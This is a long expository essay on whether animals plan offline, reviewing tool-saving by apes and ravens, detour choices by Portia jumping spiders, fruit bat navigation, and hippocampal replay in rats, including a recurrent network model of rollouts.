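Food-storing birds may have evolved special rules for caching, so some researchers prefer tasks that don't involve caching. The usual model is the "spoon test", named after a story retold by the psychologist Endel Tulving. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she takes a spoon to bed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) describes an animal version in which an animal that has previously seen a piece of apparatus must collect a suitable tool somewhere else and keep it for possible later use. Nothing present when the animal chooses should prompt the right answer.

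Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans could save tools for later use. The apes first learned to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They were then able to see the apparatus but not reach it, and some took a suitable tool when they left the room and brought it back an hour later. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results for ravens, which saved a tool for opening a box, or a token to exchange for food, for up to 17 hours. The ravens also passed up a small immediate reward in favour of the tool. Ravens do not use tools in the wild, so they are unlikely to have an inborn rule for saving them.

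Learning is a more serious alternative. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated both studies, including the animals' training, with a model that had no representation of the future. It learns two kinds of value. One is v, the strength of a response to a stimulus, and the other is w, the worth that a stimulus itself acquires by leading to something good. After each step both move towards what came next:

v ← v + α [u′ + w′ − v]

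w ← w + α [u′ + w′ − w]

The inborn value of the next stimulus is u′, its learned value is w′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a raven opens a box with a stone and finds food. Food has a high u, so the stone's w rises. After enough repetitions, the stone is worth nearly as much to the raven as the food, and taking the stone becomes rewarding in itself. The bird will then choose the stone over useless objects, and over a small piece of food if the stone's learned value is higher, without having to represent the box or the following morning.

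Lind's simulations matched the main patterns in both studies. He concluded that associative learning could not be ruled out as a complete explanation, and Brea and colleagues accept that model-free learning suffices for the tool experiments. As with caching, the simulations show that planning is not necessary for the behaviour. To test for planning, an experiment has to make the learned value of the tools a poor guide to the right choice.

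In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Different kinds of apparatus required different tools. The crows picked the tool that suited the apparatus they had seen and ignored others that had been useful before, which a general liking for useful objects cannot explain. But they had seen the apparatus only minutes before choosing, so by Gärdenfors's standard their representation of it was cued. A learned association between that apparatus and its tool could have been enough to guide the choice.

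## How spiders and bats choose routes to goals they cannot see

Unlike the ravens and crows in the tool experiments, jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can choose the correct one of two routes without any experience of the apparatus. *Portia* hunts other spiders, often in their own webs. To attack from a good position, it may take a detour of more than a metre, and it often loses sight of its prey on the way. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) notes that a jumping spider's brain would fit on a pinhead, though it sees unusually fine detail.

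### Two routes, one of which leads to prey

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested 624 female *Portia fimbriata* once each. Each spider started on top of a wooden cylinder 25 cm high, from which it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod. Each route rose from the floor as a vertical pole, ran horizontally around a corner, and ended above an opaque dish. A lure, a dead spider about *Portia*'s size, hung in one of the dishes, and the experimenters jiggled it with a magnet until the test spider turned to face it.

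To reach the lure, the spider had to climb down, cross the floor and climb the correct pole. It could not see the lure from when it left the cylinder until it was well along the route. Tarsitano and Jackson counted the first pole the spider touched as its choice.

The experimenters took precautions against simpler explanations. They coated the lure with adhesive to seal in any smell, wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests to remove chemical trails, and hid the rest of the room with white cardboard. To rule out habit, they chose at random which dish held the lure and used spiders from a laboratory colony that had never faced a detour problem.

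The experiment used six layouts, each with the lure at the end of either route. Spiders that made a choice favoured the correct pole, significantly so in five layouts. In the sixth, too few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the dishes. Some layouts required the spider to walk away from the lure or past the foot of the wrong route, but the share of correct choices did not differ detectably between layouts.

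These results describe only the spiders that attempted the task. Many touched neither pole, and most of those wandered around the base and left. Between 11:00 and 15:00, when *Portia* is less active in the wild, only five of 64 spiders chose a pole. Of the spiders that chose correctly, 35% gave up before reaching the dish.

### Taking away the prey, and adding a shortcut

In a larger comparison, *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider looked out from a tower at two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a separate walkway led to each box. Spiders of all 15 species chose the walkway to the prey significantly more often than the other.

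Once the spider had climbed down, the experimenters removed the lures from one box and the pieces of leaf from the other, so that neither the sight nor the smell of the prey could guide the spider. Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one, a success rate of 94%.

Three years later, Cross and Jackson's *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* tested whether young *Portia africana* take a detour only when they need one. Every trial had a roundabout walkway that started by leading away from the prey, and some also had a causeway straight to the prey. The display held either nine dead prey spiders or nine pieces of brown leaf of about the same size, and a wall hid it once the spider left the tower. A spider could also leave over a low wall at the opposite end.

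| Display | Causeway | Went straight ahead | Went to the walkway | Left by the exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Spiders that had seen prey mostly took the causeway when there was one and the walkway when there wasn't. Spiders that had seen leaves never went to the walkway, so a general preference for walkways cannot explain the result. The spiders took different routes after seeing the same prey, which is some evidence of response decoupling. But the objection to Sterelny's vervet also applies here, because the spiders could have a fixed response to each of two perceptions, "prey with a causeway" and "prey without one".

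The spiders often failed. With no causeway, 22 of the 60 that headed for either path walked straight ahead to the water's edge, while the other 38 went to the walkway. Cross and Jackson suggest that spiders simply followed the walkway once they had reached it, but only 12 of the 38 reached the far end within 45 minutes without doubling back.

A trial counted only if the spider looked at the relevant parts of the scene for at least four minutes in total and then approached its choice directly. These rules did not favour either path, so they cannot have produced the difference between conditions. But they excluded spiders that hesitated or changed direction on the platform, so the experiment cannot show how often *Portia* revises its choice after leaving the tower.

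### Secondary goals

Cross and Jackson conclude that *Portia* is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that works out a solution internally before acting. Hill (1979) gives a simpler explanation in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*. A spider that sees prey it cannot reach directly picks a visible object, such as a stem, that may give access to it. Hill calls this object a secondary objective, and later authors also call it a secondary goal. The spider goes there, turns to face the place where it last saw the prey, and picks another object if necessary. It can complete a long detour this way without representing the whole route.

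In one of Hill's experiments, spiders on a structure of upright rods joined by paper strips saw a fly, and the route to it lay off to one side. Four spiders had about 40 trials each. They ran towards the connecting strip in 150 of 159 trials, and usually turned to face it before setting off. Hill remarks that this behaviour, which may look like insight, is easier to explain by how few options a spider has, since it can follow a stem in only two directions.

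The explanation still requires a memory of where the prey is. Hill tested this by hiding the fly as soon as the spider began to run along a horizontal bar. If the prey is at distance D and at an angle θ from the direction of the bar, then after a run of length S its new angle θ′ is given by:

tan θ′ = D sin θ / (D cos θ − S)

For example, prey 25 cm away at 60° will be at about 71° after a run of 5 cm. A spider that remembered only the original angle would turn 60°. On average, Hill's spiders turned further than the original angle, and the angle corrected for the run predicted their turns well. One spider did this even when Hill switched off the light as it started to run, and it always turned to the correct side.

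The spider's memory of the prey is therefore stimulus-decoupled, and the spider updates it to account for its own movement. In Gärdenfors's terms the memory is still cued, because the spider has only just seen the prey. The spider also uses the memory during the journey, so it isn't evidence of offline planning.

If spiders only head for objects that bring them closer to the prey, they should fail when the correct route starts by leading away from it. *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders* (Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson) reports that *Phidippus audax* failed such a test in another study. *Portia* succeeds, so it must not rely on this rule alone.

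### Tracing a path by eye

The extra step may happen while the spider is still on the tower. Before setting off, a jumping spider scans by pivoting more or less in place and pointing its large front eyes at one object after another. In 1999 Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how *Portia labiata* scans routes before selecting one, and Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues cite their work for the view that scanning is crucial to the choice. Earlier observations by Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that the spider looks first at the prey and then at parts of the detour.

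*Portia* plans the start of its detour by "picking out an unbroken path from start to goal", according to Tarsitano (2006), quoted in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (Earl, 2023). The spider then aims at an initial objective along that path. It could do this with a simple rule: follow the structure that supports the prey until it breaks off or reaches the ground, and if it reaches the ground, go to that point.

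This rule explains most of the results. It works when the correct pole is on the far side of the tower from the prey, and when the spider has to walk past the wrong pole. It also works when the experimenters remove the prey, because the spider needs to remember only where the path began. It explains the causeway experiment if the spider prefers the more direct of two unbroken paths, and it explains the leaf trials if only prey triggers the search.

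A spider that follows this rule plans in a limited sense, because it chooses between routes before moving, according to where they lead. But the whole apparatus is in view during the choice, so the spider can trace the route with its eyes and does not need an internal transition model to work out where each path goes. The experiments therefore do not show that the spider has what Gładziejewski calls a strongly decouplable representation of the route, one it could use to compare paths while out of contact with them.

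*Extended spider cognition* (Japyassú and Laland, 2017) argues that small animals can leave some information processing to their bodies and surroundings, and so need fewer internal representations. Its main examples are spiders' webs. Cross and Jackson reject this account for *Portia*, and also reject the idea that *Portia* solves detours by simple rules. Tarsitano and Jackson searched their data for a rule based on whether routes ran clockwise, led away from the prey or passed the wrong pole, and found none. Their search would not have detected a rule about unbroken paths, because such a rule applies equally to all of those routes.

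### What the spider still remembers on the way

One of Tarsitano and Jackson's results is harder to explain if the spider remembers only where the path begins. Nearly half of the spiders that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole. Spiders on the correct route gave up there much less often, although they could not see the lure from there either. The spiders that chose wrongly may have been less motivated from the start, but that would not explain why so many stopped at the top of the pole.

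The spider may look along the next section of rod and compare that section's direction with the remembered position of the prey, though Tarsitano and Jackson say the cue is unknown. If the spider does make this comparison, it assembles or at least checks part of its route on the way.

Other experiments show that *Portia* also remembers what is at the end of the route. In one that Cross and colleagues describe, *Portia africana* viewed a group of prey from a tower, then walked to a second tower and could not see the prey while climbing it. At the top it saw the prey again, up to 21 minutes after the first view. The experimenters sometimes changed the number of prey during the climb. Spiders were less likely to continue when one had become two, or two had become three, than when the number was the same. Changes from three to four or six had no significant effect, and neither did changes in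 the size or arrangement of the prey when the number stayed the same.

The spider therefore stores some information about the goal while the goal is out of sight. Earl holds that it also keeps an action plan in working memory, the short-term store of information for current tasks. He notes that spiders climbing down the tower seemed intent on the start of the correct path, but a spider that had stored only that location would look just as intent.

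In the detour experiments described here, a spider that has reached the correct pole or walkway only has to keep going, so these experiments don't distinguish a stored route from a stored starting point. Experimenters could tell the two apart by putting a fork halfway along the walkway, out of sight of the prey, with the correct branch at first leading away from the prey. A spider that remembered only the start of the path and the direction of the prey should then take the wrong branch.

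### Short routes and routes with prey

Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues tested two species of spider, *Trite planiceps*, which lives among upright flax leaves, and *Marpissa marina*, which lives on flat rocky shores. They offered the spiders four routes, two 25 cm long and two 55 cm. One short and one long route led to a dead housefly, and the others led to a bare disc of cork. The spiders could see all four ends from the starting platform but not after leaving it. Black screens hid the room, and the experimenters randomized the lures' positions and the arena's orientation and wiped the arena with ethanol between tests.

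| Species | Short, with prey | Short, no prey | Long, with prey | Long, no prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trite* (53 spiders) | 24 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| *Marpissa* (63 spiders) | 15 | 15 | 21 | 12 |

*Trite* strongly preferred short routes but had no significant preference for routes with prey, and 22 of the 53 went to an empty platform. Neither preference was significant in *Marpissa*. *Trite*'s preference suggests that it assessed route length in some way before climbing, but preferring short routes regardless of where they lead is not planning to reach prey.

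*Trite* has completed 125 cm detours when a moving lure stayed in view. Losing sight of the goal may therefore be the main difficulty, although choosing among four routes is also harder than choosing between two. The direction a spider faced just before leaving did not reliably predict its route in either species. In Tarsitano's 2006 experiment, by contrast, 19 of 26 *Portia* went to the side they had initially faced. This contrast supports the view that *Portia* usually chooses before it sets off, but it is also a reason not to assume the same of jumping spiders in general.

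*Portia* also compares routes when it isn't hunting. In *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks* (2019), Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and colleagues gave *Portia fimbriata* and *Trite* several ways to escape from a stressful situation. *Portia* was more likely to choose the shortest and easiest routes, while *Trite* decided and escaped faster. Some spiders of both species ignored the routes provided and found shortcuts.

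### Fruit bats and distant trees

Unlike a spider on a tower, which can see its whole route, an Egyptian fruit bat in its roost cannot see a tree several kilometres away. Researchers can follow these bats through the night with tracking devices, but they have much less control over what a wild bat sees and smells.

In 2011 Asaf Tsoar and colleagues released bats 44 km from their cave, and the bats flew back to the cave or to a familiar fruit tree. They were too far away to see or smell the goal, and they could not retrace their outward route because they had not flown it. Bats released in a deep crater 84 km away were disoriented at first, while bats released on its rim flew home directly. The bats seem to work out their position from distant landmarks and use it to head for a goal they cannot see.

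Shortcuts provide further evidence for a map. Suppose a bat knows two trees, one 3 km north of its cave and the other 4 km east of the cave, and has always travelled between them through the cave. If it has stored both positions, it can subtract one from the other and fly 5 km south-east, straight from the first tree to the second. In the field, it is hard to tell whether a route is new to the bat. A 2020 study by Lee Harten and colleagues therefore tracked young bats from their first flights outdoors, and found that they took new shortcuts.

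In the same year, Sivan Toledo and colleagues reported frequent shortcuts among 172 wild bats tracked over four years, and used simulations to rule out several ways of navigating without a map. A landmark near the destination tree could still have guided some of these flights. Even a true shortcut requires only a state model and one calculation of direction, so the bat does not have to imagine and compare several routes.

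### Which trees still have fruit

In *Time-mapping and future-oriented behavior in free-ranging wild fruit bats*, Harten, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether bats also keep track of time. They recorded every tree that young bats visited over many months, and sometimes kept the bats from going out to forage. According to Tel Aviv University's *Can Bats Think Ahead of Time?*, bats kept in for one day returned to the trees they had visited the night before. After a week, experienced bats avoided trees that had stopped bearing fruit in the meantime, but inexperienced bats did not.

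This resembles the outcome-devaluation test, because the trees lost their value while the bats had no chance to visit them. A bat that relied only on the trees' old values, or on routine, would have gone back. The bats could have been helped by smelling what fruit others in the colony had been eating. Inexperienced bats failed, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively, since bats might have to learn what such smells mean.

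The result still does not require planning. Over earlier months, a bat could have learned that a certain kind of tree is not worth visiting a week after it last fed well there, much as the simulated jays of Brea and colleagues learned to stop searching for old crickets. The bat would then have an up-to-date expectation about a tree it could not see, which is a stimulus-decoupled state model, without working out the results of different flights.

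Harten and colleagues also argue that bats decide where to go before they leave the colony. Bats usually flew straight to a particular tree, sometimes for 20 or 30 minutes, and passed other trees, including good ones they had used the day before. They flew faster to more distant trees. This is the strongest evidence, because a bat that chose its destination on the way would have no reason to match its speed to the distance. But a bat could also have learned a speed for a route it had flown many times.

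The researchers interpret flying past nearer food as delayed gratification, but the distant tree could also just have had a higher stored value. According to Tel Aviv University, the first bats to leave chose fruit rich in sugar, while later ones sought protein. If the same bat switched between trees as its needs changed, its memory of them would meet Papineau's criterion for response decoupling. However, the early and late leavers could have been different bats with different preferences. The flights are good evidence that a bat often has a destination when it leaves, but they do not show whether it compared the likely results of visiting several trees or just flew to the one it currently valued most.

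## Brain recordings of routes not yet taken

Tracking shows which tree a bat flies to, but not whether it considered others before leaving. Brain recordings can help answer this question in rats and mice. Some of their neurons fire when the animal is at a particular place and, at certain moments, when it is somewhere else.

### Tolman's map and place cells

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats familiar with a maze could work out shortcuts to food, and new routes when he blocked the old ones. He concluded that a rat has a cognitive map, an internal model of its surroundings that lets it predict where an action will lead, even on a route it has never taken. To get around a blocked path, a rat needs both a state model of where things are and a transition model that includes which places connect.

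*The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery of place cells in 1971 as the first neural evidence for such a map. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Some place cells also carry information about what the animal will do next. When a rat is on the stem of a T-shaped maze, "splitter cells" fire differently depending on whether it is about to turn left or right.

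To decode a position from this firing, researchers first let the rat explore and measure how often each cell fires at each place. They then take a short window of firing and calculate how probable each place is. If the window lasts τ seconds, cell i fires nᵢ times in it, and fᵢ(x) is that cell's usual rate at place x, the standard formula is:

P(x | n) ∝ [∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ] × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

The formula assumes that cells fire independently and that every place is equally likely beforehand. Suppose cell A fires ten times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, and cell B does the reverse. If A fires twice within 100 milliseconds and B is silent, the left arm is 100 times as likely as the right.

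A decoder of this kind is a probe, so a correct reading does not show that the rat uses the information. The decoder also produces a best estimate for any burst of firing, even a random one, so researchers compare its results with those from shuffled data, made for example by swapping the cells' identities.

### Sweeps ahead of a moving rat

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from place cells while rats paused at a junction. The position decoded from these cells moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other. These forward sweeps look like the first part of a search, but they do not show that the rat evaluated or compared the two arms.

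Sweeps occur during the theta rhythm, a regular wave of hippocampal activity that is strong while a rat explores. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that the firing could alternate between two upcoming paths about eight times a second, in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but did not appear to control which path they took. The alternation could keep both options available to another part of the brain that chooses between them, but the recordings do not show this.

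Sweeps also change with learning. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), rats had to return to a remembered reward location, and their place cells increasingly represented the path ahead as trials went on. This increase was similar in correct and error trials, though they differed in other ways, so representing more of the path ahead was not enough for a correct choice.

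Replay occurs when the rat is asleep or has stopped, often to eat. The theta rhythm is weak at these times, and many place cells fire in a burst that lasts about a tenth of a second. The burst usually coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a brief electrical oscillation at 150 to 250 cycles a second.

### Sequences towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether replay predicts where a rat will go. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well before it could get more at the Home well, which changed only from one day to the next. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip Home combined a new starting point with the known goal.

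The team recorded from up to 250 cells at once and found 144 to 373 replayed paths per session. These were 40 to 199 cm long and lasted 104 milliseconds on average. Replays that began while the rat was away from Home ended at Home more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including in the first 19 trials.

Pfeiffer and Foster could rule out several simpler explanations. The rats had spent more time at some other wells, but replay did not favour those. The rats did not tend to face Home beforehand, so the sequences did not just represent whatever was in front of them. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than Home, replay still matched its upcoming path and represented Home less.

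Part of the match could come from how replay works rather than from planning. *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) found that replay tends not to repeat itself, and that just after a rat stops, replay avoids the path the rat has just taken. Since a foraging rat seldom retraces its steps exactly, this avoidance alone could make replay resemble the next path more than the last one, but it would not make replays end at Home.

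These replays are stimulus-decoupled because they represent places where the rat is not. By Gärdenfors's standard they are probably still cued, since the rat is in the same arena and visited Home a few minutes earlier. They are part of offline planning only if they influence the rat's choice of route. A rat that had already chosen a route for another reason might still replay it, and the replay would then have played no part in the choice.

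### Replay around new barriers

The open arena had no obstacles. *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) used a smaller task with nine wells and placed barriers in six of 12 possible positions, which allows 924 arrangements. The arrangement and the Home well changed each session. Rats could see and smell through the barriers, so rearranging them greatly changed the possible routes but had little effect on the view across the arena.

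The researchers gave each step of a replayed path a high score if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and a low score if it ran straight at one. They then scored the same replays against the other 923 barrier arrangements. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the real arrangement scored higher than 95% of the alternatives. Chance would produce one or two such sessions. A rat was also more likely to visit Home after a replay that ended there.

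Most place fields stayed where they were, so the cells' map of places was mostly fixed. Between neighbouring sessions, 58% of comparisons of individual cells showed a stable pattern, as did 87% of comparisons of the whole population's firing at a given position. But the order in which the cells fired during replay changed with the connections between places, and this change is better evidence of a transition model than the place fields are. The rats had been walking around the barriers since the session began, so the model might be only a record of recent steps, but joining such steps together can still produce a usable route.

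### Replay of places the rat was not about to visit

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, reached the opposite conclusion about planning. They trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. A rat had to find this goal arm and keep returning to it. After four to 15 rewards, the goal moved without warning. Before every choice, the rat had to wait at a port in the centre for two to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

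If replay supports planning, then during this wait rats should often replay the arm they are about to choose, or replaying an arm should at least change how likely they are to visit it. Neither happened consistently. Replay favoured the upcoming arm only slightly, and not in every rat, and that arm appeared less than once per trial on average. Rats that knew the goal replayed the correct arm no less before errors than before correct choices. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to choose more often before errors.

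While rats searched for a new goal, they replayed the previous goal arm more than any other. It accounted for about 20% of the replays of arms before a choice, compared with 12.5% if all eight arms were equally likely. The preference lasted through at least two further changes of goal, long after the rats had stopped visiting that arm regularly. Replaying the arm did not change how likely they were to return to it. Among arms that had not been a goal that day, the rats more often replayed those they had not visited for more than five trials.

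Gillespie and colleagues suggest that earlier studies mistook the effect of reward for planning, because Home was both the next destination and the place with the most rewards. In their task, replay of the current goal became reliably more frequent only after about five rewards at that goal. This explanation fits the replays that ended at Home, but not those before trips elsewhere in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, which matched the coming path and represented Home less.

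The tasks also differ in that a rat in the open arena has to put together a route, whereas a rat in the eight-arm maze only has to remember which arm to enter. Replay might help with the first task and be unnecessary for the second.

The studies also differed in which events they counted as replay. Gillespie and colleagues could decode a continuous path or position from about 95% of ripples, while Pfeiffer and Foster accepted between 25% and 44% of their candidate bursts, and Widloski and Foster only about 6%. With a permissive criterion, a small group of planning events could go unnoticed among many others. But Gillespie and colleagues found no consistent link with behaviour even when they separately examined replays that ran outward into an arm and the last replay before each choice.

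Two studies from 2026 again found activity that predicts the next route. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) recorded from five mice as they waited behind a door at the foot of a Y-shaped maze. From the third day, a decoder could predict better than chance whether a mouse would go left or right. But the experimenters put the water in a random arm each time, so the mice had no better choice to work out. The activity may show that a mouse had already settled on a side, but it doesn't show how the mouse did so.

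*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that firing sequences in the three seconds before animals set off differed by destination. This is also a correlation, so the sequences may help select the destination or may result from a selection made elsewhere.

### What replay might be for

If replay serves planning, a rat replays a possible route, another part of the brain evaluates it, and the result affects the next move. The planner that Brea and colleagues built for simulated jays worked this way. Replay could instead update stored values for later use, as in the example of the thirsty rat. Or it could protect memories at risk of fading, the function Gillespie and colleagues favour.

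Replay may also train the brain's models of the world. Nalluru and colleagues compare the hippocampus to a machine-learning system that generates its own examples during a "sleep" phase and learns from them. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) gives evidence that replay helps build the brain's spatial map. After a place cell fired in a replay, its place field changed at the replayed location. When doors in a four-room maze locked partway through an experiment, new place fields appeared at a locked door after replay there.

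Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule that treats planning and the updating of values as the same process. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, describe the rule and extend it. It assumes that each replayed step updates the stored value of one action a in one state s, and that the most useful update should come first:

Priority(s, a) = Gain(s, a) × Need(s)

Gain is how much more reward the animal would get per visit to s because the update changed what it does there. Need is how often it can expect to visit s, with later visits counted for less. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, a single visit two steps from now gives s a need of 0.9² = 0.81, and a single visit 20 steps from now gives it a need of about 0.12. In this example, a rat always takes the action with the highest stored value.

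| Possible update | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction two steps away: right rises from 2 to 10, left stays at 4 | 6 | 0.81 | 4.9 |
| Junction 20 steps away: right rises from 2 to 24, left stays at 4 | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Junction two steps away: left rises from 4 to 8, right stays at 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The first update has the highest priority, although the second would bring a larger improvement. The third has no priority because the rat would turn left anyway.

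The rule can produce both backward and forward replay. When a rat finds unexpected food, gain is high for the step that led to it and then, once that step has a new value, for the step before. Replay therefore tends to run backwards from the food. Before a journey, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards.

This account predicts that replay will match the next choice only some of the time, which fits the mixed results. It explains the persistent replay of old goals less well, because need is low for an arm the rat seldom enters. The original rule also assumes that the animal knows its environment, so it doesn't explain why the animal would replay a route just because something might have changed there.

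Antonov and Dayan extend the rule by including the animal's uncertainty in the state. In their example, one lever is known to give a reward 51% of the time, while another has an expected rate of 50% but might be much better or worse. The original rule favours the known lever. Suppose the animal has two pulls left and considers every rate for the uncertain lever equally likely. Two pulls of the known lever bring 1.02 rewards on average. If the animal tries the uncertain lever first, it expects 0.50 rewards from that pull. If the pull succeeds, it raises its estimate for that lever to 67% and pulls it again; otherwise, it switches to the known lever. The expected total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.51, or about 1.09.

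In the extended model, replay can pass this benefit back to the present choice, so uncertain options can have priority. This might help explain why rats replayed neglected arms in a maze where the goal kept moving. However, the model would also predict that such replay makes a rat more willing to explore those arms. Gillespie and colleagues found no sign that replaying an arm changed the next choice.

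### A network that learns when to think

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) explore how replay could affect a choice within a fraction of a second, without changes to the connections between neurons. They built an artificial network that can either move or spend time on an imagined rollout. They compared its behaviour with that of 94 people on the same task, and its rollouts with replay in rats.

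The task takes place in a four-by-four maze with a reward hidden in one square. A player who leaves the maze on one side re-enters on the opposite side. Finding the reward sends the player to a random square, and the player then has to return to the reward as often as possible before 20 seconds are up. The walls and the reward's location then change.

The network has 100 recurrent units, whose activity at each step depends on their activity at the previous step as well as on new input. This lets them retain what the network has found in the current maze. The input includes the network's position, the walls, its last action and any reward. The network uses the units' activity to compute a probability for each of five actions, which are the four directions of movement and a rollout. It also learns a state model, which predicts the goal's position, and a transition model, which predicts the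 square each move will lead to.

In a rollout, the network samples a move from its own policy, predicts the resulting square and uses this prediction as the input for the next imagined move. It stops after eight moves, or earlier if it predicts that it has reached the goal. The sequence of moves then becomes part of its input, along with a signal for whether it reached the goal. The rollout adds no new information about the maze, but it gives the network more time to compute with the information it already has.

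A real move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, and a rollout takes 120. A rollout is therefore worthwhile if it shortens the remaining journey by more than 0.3 moves on average. Training made any action that led to more reward more probable, including starting a rollout. The researchers did not program in any rule for when to use one. Training took eight million episodes, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possible ones. The researchers then fixed the network's connections, so any later adaptation to a new maze had to come from its activity.

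The trained network used rollouts on about 30% of its steps, mostly at the start of a journey and far from the goal. To test whether rollouts helped, Jensen and colleagues forced the network to make a set number of them just after it first found the goal. The more rollouts it made, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return. This benefit was much smaller when the researchers blocked the rollouts' results from reaching the network, so it came mainly from the content of the rollouts rather than the extra computing time. Extra computing time alone can help some networks that solve puzzles. Performance also fell when the researchers prevented rollouts, or shuffled their timing without changing their number.

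They also compared rollouts from the same history that did and did not reach the goal. The network became more likely to take the first imagined move after a successful rollout and less likely after an unsuccessful one. This shows that the network plans offline, though the researchers had built in the ability to make rollouts. The network learned when to make them and how to use the results.

The comparison with people gives weaker support. Jensen and colleagues estimated thinking time by taking people's response times and subtracting the time they needed to see and respond when the screen showed them the best route. People thought longer at the start of a journey and far from the goal, where the network also made more rollouts. But their thinking time had a correlation of only 0.19 with the network's probability of a rollout, and a higher correlation, 0.27, with distance from the goal alone.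 After the researchers took distance into account, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, still above chance.

The comparison with rats used a reanalysis of 37 of Widloski and Foster's sessions. The direction in which a replay began matched the rat's next move more often if the replay reached Home without crossing a barrier. There was no significant difference when the rat did not know where the next reward was. These results would be expected if successful replays encourage the rat to move in the direction they began, but a rat that is already likely to go the right way may also replay the right way more often.

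To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at series of at least three replays during a single stop. Later replays in a series were more likely to reach Home, as if each had improved the next. The difference from the first replay was clear for the third (p = 0.009) but less clear for the second (p = 0.068). Rats may instead stop replaying once a replay reaches Home, in which case a long series would tend to begin with failures even if no replay affected another. The researchers could not exclude this explanation, but they consider it less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

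### Changing what the animal represents

In the network, researchers could change the outcome of a rollout and observe the effect on the next move. Most interventions in animals are less precise. According to *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (2015), rats with damage to the hippocampus often failed to take the best detour when a barrier blocked a learned route. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can follow new routes to a stable goal without a working hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus also removes much more than replay, including the memory of where things are.

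In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats with brief electrical pulses. The rats became worse at choices that required them to remember which arm of the maze they had just visited, but not at a simpler part of the task. The pulses interrupted every detected ripple, whatever path it represented. In 2020 Igor Gridchyn and colleagues instead decoded which of two environments a sleeping rat was replaying and disrupted replay of only one. The rat later remembered that environment less well. This is evidence that the content of replay matters for memory, but the experiment did not test planning.

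Other experiments have changed which places the cells represent. Also in 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate selected place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor. When the researchers activated cells with place fields at the reward zone, the mice licked for a reward before reaching the zone. The places that these cells represent can therefore drive behaviour. But the mice behaved as if they were already at the reward, not as if they were considering a route to it.

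Rats can also control these representations. In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues used a brain-machine interface to decode locations from the hippocampal place cells of rats in virtual reality. In one task, the rat could move through the virtual arena only by activating the representation of where it needed to go. In another, the rat stayed in place and used the same method to move an object to a goal and hold it there for several seconds. In 2025 Michael Coulter and colleagues reported that rats could learn to activate the representation of a distant location more often when doing so earned a reward.

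These are perhaps the clearest demonstrations that an animal can control place representations that are decoupled from stimuli. But the activity had its effect through the interface or the reward, so the results do not show that rats use the same ability to compare routes.

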